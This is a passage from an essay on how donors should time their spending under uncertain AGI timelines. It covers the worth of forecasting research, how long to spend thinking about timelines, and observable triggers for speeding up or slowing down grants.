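With the low threshold, the early plan reaches 15 units within three years and succeeds whatever happens, so there is no penalty for planning too early. The early plan never reaches the high threshold. Only a twenty-year wait gives any chance of success in that case, so the late plan is better even for a donor who believes the early forecast.

In Cook's model, fast growth, research that goes out of date and a hard problem all count against spending early, which probably explains why planning too early does badly there. The claim that giving too early does little harm is most plausible when good projects are plentiful, a modest amount of early work is enough, or early entrants have much higher leverage. That may well describe a donor funding an overlooked project with room to grow, but probably not a billionaire trying to empty a foundation in two years.

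### What a better forecast is worth

A donor can also pay for research to improve the forecast. Suppose the early and late forecasts are equally likely to be right, and a research project will determine which one is. The table shows the most a donor with 100 units should pay for the project.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Most it is worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 units |
| 75% | 2 units |
| 100% | 8 units |

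Knowing the exact year of arrival would be worth 28 units, but nobody can provide that information. The value of an answer is roughly proportional to the square of how far its accuracy is above 50%, so an answer only slightly more accurate than 50% is worth very little. Delay also reduces the value of a perfect answer, from 8 units to about 2 if it arrives after three years.

Research that is right three quarters of the time would be worth about $20,000 to someone with a million dollars, so reading the free forecasts is the better option. But many donors can use the same research, so funders with $4 billion between them could pay up to $80 million for it if they would all act on the answer.

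In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until the events happen. If he is right, the bottom row of the table is unattainable. Forecasting research is then worth funding when it tests a disagreement that would greatly change spending, such as whether AI research can speed itself up without much more computing power. Moving a median forecast by six months hardly justifies the funding if the plan runs for twenty years.

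*Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* was more sceptical, arguing that forecasting had already provided much of its value by establishing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. Its author no longer stands by it, and forecasts have since moved enough to change what a donor should do this year. The post also describes David Collingridge's dilemma, that people who intervene early know too little, while those who intervene late find things hard to change. His answer was to take reversible steps. For example, a donor could promise a new organisation three years of support but review the amount each year.

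Time spent on forecasting has a cost as well. Cook tried a rough model of this, which he called highly flawed. In a simplified version, someone has N years left before AGI and spends T of them thinking about timelines, which raises their output by a share g in each remaining year. The thinking pays off if

T < N·g/(1 + g)

The limit on time spent thinking is four months with two years left and a gain of 20%, and more than four years with 17 years left and a gain of 35%. Both limits assume that the thinking is certain to uncover a large mistake, so the sensible amount is usually much less.

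Research on how quickly good projects run out could be as useful as research on when AI will arrive. A donor who uses the middle forecast but assumes η = ½ when it is really 0.9 loses 13%, nearly as much as from using the wrong extreme forecast. Donors can also learn something about how quickly projects run out from their own grants.

RAND also points out that forecasts can affect what they predict. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon can attract money and talent to AI companies and so speed up its arrival. The risk is small if a donor's estimate stays private, but a donor who pays for a widely read forecast should take it into account.

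### When to change the plan

An observation should change the plan if it was much more likely under one forecast than under the other. Starting from even odds, an observation three times as likely under the early forecast raises the early forecast's probability to 75%. The simple donor's first gift should then rise from 15.2 units to 20.1. An observation equally likely under both forecasts shouldn't change the plan, however impressive it is.

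RAND rates growth in computing power and investment as robust signals, but another year of that growth would do little to show whether early or late forecasts are right, because both kinds of forecaster usually expect it to continue. A sharp fall in investment would be more informative, because early forecasts depend more on investment.

RAND suggests two triggers for abandoning the assumption of a long timeline: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. On a loose reading, AI has already met the first. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, reports that AI has completed easily checked software tasks that would take people months or years, though it did much worse on messier work. A donor who uses a trigger like this should write down beforehand what kind of task counts, how often AI must succeed and whose measurement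 will decide whether the trigger has been met.

Progress ahead of a trend can also be a trigger for replanning. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes forecasts for 2026 that the forecaster found much too conservative within a month. At the time of the forecasts, the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A donor could have decided in January to replan if AI reached the level projected for December by the summer. One test result can be a fluke, so waiting for a second measure to confirm it is safer, such as revenue or the share of research that AI does inside companies.

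The reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes a good example of a checkable condition for changing a forecast. Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model really made the company's employees four times as productive. He specified the measure, the threshold and the size of the revision, but outsiders would have to rely on what the company and its staff report.

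A donor also needs triggers for slowing down, which are easy to forget because no single event shows that AI will take longer. Someone who speeds up now because of the AI Futures Project's November forecast could decide today to return to a slower schedule if there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. A treaty that pauses AI development would be a reason to slow down sooner, as would a year in which the length of tasks AI can complete barely grew.

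Missing a trigger does little harm if the donor checks often. In the simple case, a donor who raises the gift from 15.2 units to 20.1 on a false alarm, and corrects it a year later, loses 0.2% of the expected good. Ignoring a real alarm for a year loses about as much. But that example assumes AI is at least three years away. If it may be only one or two years away, a year is far too long between checks. RAND also thinks annual assessments are too slow if transformative capabilities could emerge in the late 2020s. Checking every quarter fits the AI Futures Project's revisions, and a donor can ignore any change of less than ten percentage points. To be able to act on a warning when it comes, donors also need some money in assets they can sell quickly and a list of grants ready to make.
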